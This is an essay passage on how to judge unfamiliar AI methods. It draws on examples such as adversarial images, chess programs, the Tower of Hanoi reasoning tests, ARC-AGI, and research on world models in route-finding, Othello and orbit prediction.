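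It suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, just as they did in the trusted cases. If a thief has fooled both, they agree for a different reason. The program would test whether the normal explanation accounts for this agreement, regardless of how the diamond was kept safe. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it has a better account of explanations. Without this test, a flag shows only that the method is new, and somebody still has to decide whether it is a clever defence or a theft.

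## Whether an unfamiliar method is an unintelligent one

Someone who has to tell a clever defence from a theft may reject the defence just because it looks odd. Some philosophers think critics of AI often make the same error, mistaking a strange method for a stupid one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks as we do. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They deny that anyone can rank all intelligences on a single scale, because there are very many kinds of goal and environment and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. An AI system may be brilliant at some tasks and make errors at others that few people would make. So neither one bizarre error nor a high IQ score shows whether it has general intelligence.

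Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier changes its answer. Critics took these errors as proof that classifiers had never learned the concepts they seemed to know. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid.

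That is a good reply to anyone who infers stupidity from one odd mistake, but it is less helpful for judging a particular solution. The pink stain in the tissue images was also a real feature, but it was a bad cue for cancer. A cue that people can't see may be more or less reliable than the stain, and a judge can't tell which from its strangeness.

### Chess programs

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to about 200 million positions a second. It looked several moves ahead, used a formula to score the positions it reached, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. No person plays like that, but the search worked in positions that nobody had stored, and it chose moves because of what they would lead to. Its good moves were therefore not memorised, lucky or based on an irrelevant cue.

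Daniel Dennett thought people exaggerated the difference between Deep Blue and Kasparov. In *Higher Games* (2007), he argued that Kasparov's brain must also search a huge tree of moves and prune it with rules of thumb. Dennett called what such systems have "competence without comprehension". Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite understands the design, and natural selection produced wings without understanding flight. He thought comprehension itself comes in degrees and is built from competences of this kind.

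If Dennett is right, a method can be excellent even though nothing in the system understands why it works. But Clever Hans was also competent without comprehension, and only when the questioner knew the answer. On Dennett's argument, a lack of understanding is no reason to call a method bad, but the judge still has to find out when the method works.

People can sometimes learn from a strange method. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its internal numbers for patterns connected with its choice of moves. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns and then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on a new set of puzzles afterwards.

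So some of what looked alien in AlphaZero's play was good chess that people hadn't discovered. The experiment had only four players, too few to measure how much they learned, and the researchers had chosen concepts that seemed teachable. Concepts that nobody can learn might be just as good, but this experiment couldn't test that.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models get impressive results but doubts the usual explanation. He told Quanta Magazine that they perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, a model absorbs many examples of what solution steps look like and combines similar steps into a plausible result, which something else can then verify. He thinks the model usually hasn't learned the algorithm.

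This would explain why models have improved so steadily at mathematics and programming, where automatic checks provide clear training signals. It would also explain why they fail on long problems. Kambhampati uses the term "inference horizon" for how far a model's training allows it to follow a series of steps. Newer models seem able to follow longer series, though the improvement is uneven.

The hypothesis is hard to test because "approximate" can cover anything from copying a stored proof, which is plainly retrieval, to combining a thousand familiar steps into a proof nobody has written, which many mathematicians would call mathematics. Unless the hypothesis predicts where models will fail, it amounts to the claim that they learn from examples. The natural prediction is that a model will do worse on problems less like its training examples, even when they need no more steps.

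Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that people want a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not they call that reasoning. A strange system can do this, as Deep Blue did. Google DeepMind released a related test in November 2026, which checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when asked again or in slightly different ways (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). Consistency alone isn't enough, though, because the pupil who crosses out shared digits can do so every time.

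### The "Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran the best-known test of whether models can keep applying an algorithm. They used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom.

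On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of room to write more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for two of the puzzles into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same size.

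Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on two puzzles fit Kambhampati's prediction well. It nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, in 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. River Crossing also offers more choices at each move, but an 11-move solution still leaves far fewer possibilities to search than the 255-move Tower of Hanoi solutions at which models began to fail.

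*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, argues that the tests failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". It objects that models ran out of room. A 15-disc puzzle takes 32,767 moves, and the limit of about 64,000 text fragments would leave fewer than two for each. That is a fair objection to the largest puzzles, but it can't explain failures on puzzles that take 255 moves. The comment also points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, but this doesn't explain the failures with three pairs.

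Its third objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. Longer solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish 255 moves (eight discs) without an error about 77% of the time, 1,023 moves (ten discs) about 36% of the time, and 4,095 moves (12 discs) less than 2% of the time. A graph of these scores would look like a collapse, even though the model used the same method throughout.

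Occasional slips don't explain all the results. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten. If the chance of a slip were the same on every move, the first error should come at about the same point on average, however many discs there are. *LEAD* (2026) examines a way to separate the two explanations by giving a model the best strategy and the current position of the discs, and asking for only the next move, so that the model can't lose its place in a long text.

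*A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a sceptical essay in Communications of the ACM, admits that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. The comparison with people is a good reason not to infer from the models' failure that they can't think, but it doesn't help a user who needs the right 255 moves.

Anyone with access to the models could test Sébastien Bubeck's claim that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He said that it would be interesting to revisit the results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses on a set of nine puzzles, but the models it covers, such as GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2, came before GPT-5.5. Even if a newer model solved the puzzle with 12 discs, Kambhampati could say that its horizon had merely moved.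 A better test would change the rules of the puzzle, so that examples from the web no longer helped.

### Standards that don't depend on human likeness

Several standards for a good method don't depend on how people think. The most obvious is whether the method generalises, which the puzzles were meant to measure. A judge who uses this standard has to say which new cases matter, since even crossing out digits works on some fractions besides 16/64.

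Another standard, which Shieber used against Block's table, is whether the system has a compact rule instead of stored cases. This standard counts against memorisation but not against shortcuts, since crossing out digits is also a compact rule. It is also unclear whether the language models that add numbers with hundreds of rough rules meet it.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a third standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, but one needs a thousand games and the other a billion. Chollet would count the first as more intelligent. Deep Blue scores badly by this standard because its engineers supplied most of its skill.

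The latest version of his test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from earlier in 2026 went wrong. In one game GPT-5.5 correctly noticed a mirror effect but never acted on it, and kept considering other games such as Tetris and Frogger. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to settle on a false theory and pursue it.

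Models have improved quickly on these tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though only with a special test setup. On the previous version, the best competition score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

Such scores are evidence about a system's ability to learn, but a judge can't tell from them whether a particular solution is sound, because a system that learns quickly may also learn shortcuts quickly.

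### Directions without a map

Many researchers would add that a good method should rest on a world model, an internal representation of how the relevant part of the world works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that gave driving directions between intersections in Manhattan had one. They trained the networks on millions of lists of turns and never showed them a map. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

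Earlier studies had tested for a world model by checking whether each predicted move was legal. Using a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, Vafa and colleagues show how weak that test is. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will pass, because columns are so rarely full that its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

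Their own test checks whether a network treats different routes to the same place as equivalent. Two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways, however they got there. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, where 1 is perfect.

The weakness showed up when the researchers introduced detours, replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and a 10% chance reduced it to 8%.

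A network trained on random wanderings through the city coped much better, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when each turn had a 50% chance of a detour. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added the same number of random errors to correct routes, the resulting map was much more accurate, so a few slips couldn't fully explain the fault. The network that handled detours best therefore had an impossible map. A judge who finds a faulty world model has reason to expect trouble somewhere, but can't tell from that alone where or how much.

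### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, which let him predict where it would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them. His law, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

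Researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sets of orbits, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect. They then gave it a few examples of a new task and looked at how it handled the remaining cases, because the way a learner goes beyond its examples reveals what it assumes. A network that had learned Newton's law should be able to predict forces easily after a few examples.

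The network did badly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses and positions, the same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions, so the task was possible. The researchers conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb.

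They also gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet and ten of the forces on it, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining forces were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three, so this small experiment tested whether they would recognise when to use it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them like separate words, so the network wasn't told which intervals were close together. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the network would learn to recover from its own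 mistakes.

Their network still didn't find Newton's law when it could see 100 earlier positions. Its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When they let it see only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the force appeared almost perfectly. A little mechanics shows why. Over a short time *t*, a planet's next position is roughly

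2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × *t*².

Given only two positions, the network has to compute the acceleration, which gives the force. The experiment shows that this kind of network can represent Newton's law, but the researchers' setup allowed few alternatives. They also had to know which quantity to look for, and finding it in the network's internal numbers doesn't prove that the network used it.

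The network that fitted ellipses also made the better predictions, because small errors affected it less. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call it a curve-fitter, and speculate that it would fail in situations unlike its training while a network that had learned the force law would succeed. In both teams' simulations the planets didn't attract one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. For those orbits, fitting an ellipse is a compact method that works on new cases and relies on nothing irrelevant. It would become a shortcut only if someone used it where orbits aren't ellipses, for instance near a planet heavy enough to pull its neighbours off course.

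There is a similar dispute about networks trained on the board game Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes evidence that a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board, and that changing this representation changes the moves it predicts. Vafa's team found that such networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the legal moves right. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to training, which directly rewards a network for representing only the squares that affect the next move.

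Training on Othello hardly improved one network's score on the measure that Vafa's team used. The network was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. But after further training to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. It had evidently learned a good deal about the board that the measure didn't detect. Across network types, those that scored better on the measure still tended to do better on new tasks.

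The choice of training examples seems to matter as much as the type of network. A network learned more about Manhattan from random wanderings than from efficient routes, and in Othello, artificial games worked better than championship games. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) likewise finds that language models partly recover the rules of planning problems after training on carefully chosen examples.

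### Facts and the word "intelligent"

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether GPT-5.5 and its successors can carry out the Tower of Hanoi algorithm for 12 discs. Another factual question is whether models do worse on problems unlike their training examples when the number of steps is the same, as Kambhampati's hypothesis predicts. Whether a network calculates a force when it predicts an orbit is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer.

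Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all of this. Two physicists could agree that a network fits an ellipse, predicts new orbits accurately and can't predict forces, and still disagree about whether it understands planetary motion. Deep Blue is intelligent within the narrow range of chess by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, but has little intelligence by Chollet's, and Block would want to know how rich its processing was. They could all agree about how it chose its moves and how well it would play in future games.

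The choice of words still affects what people expect. In a 1976 paper that Quanta Magazine quotes, Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood. His advice applies equally to a model's "reasoning" and its "retrieval".
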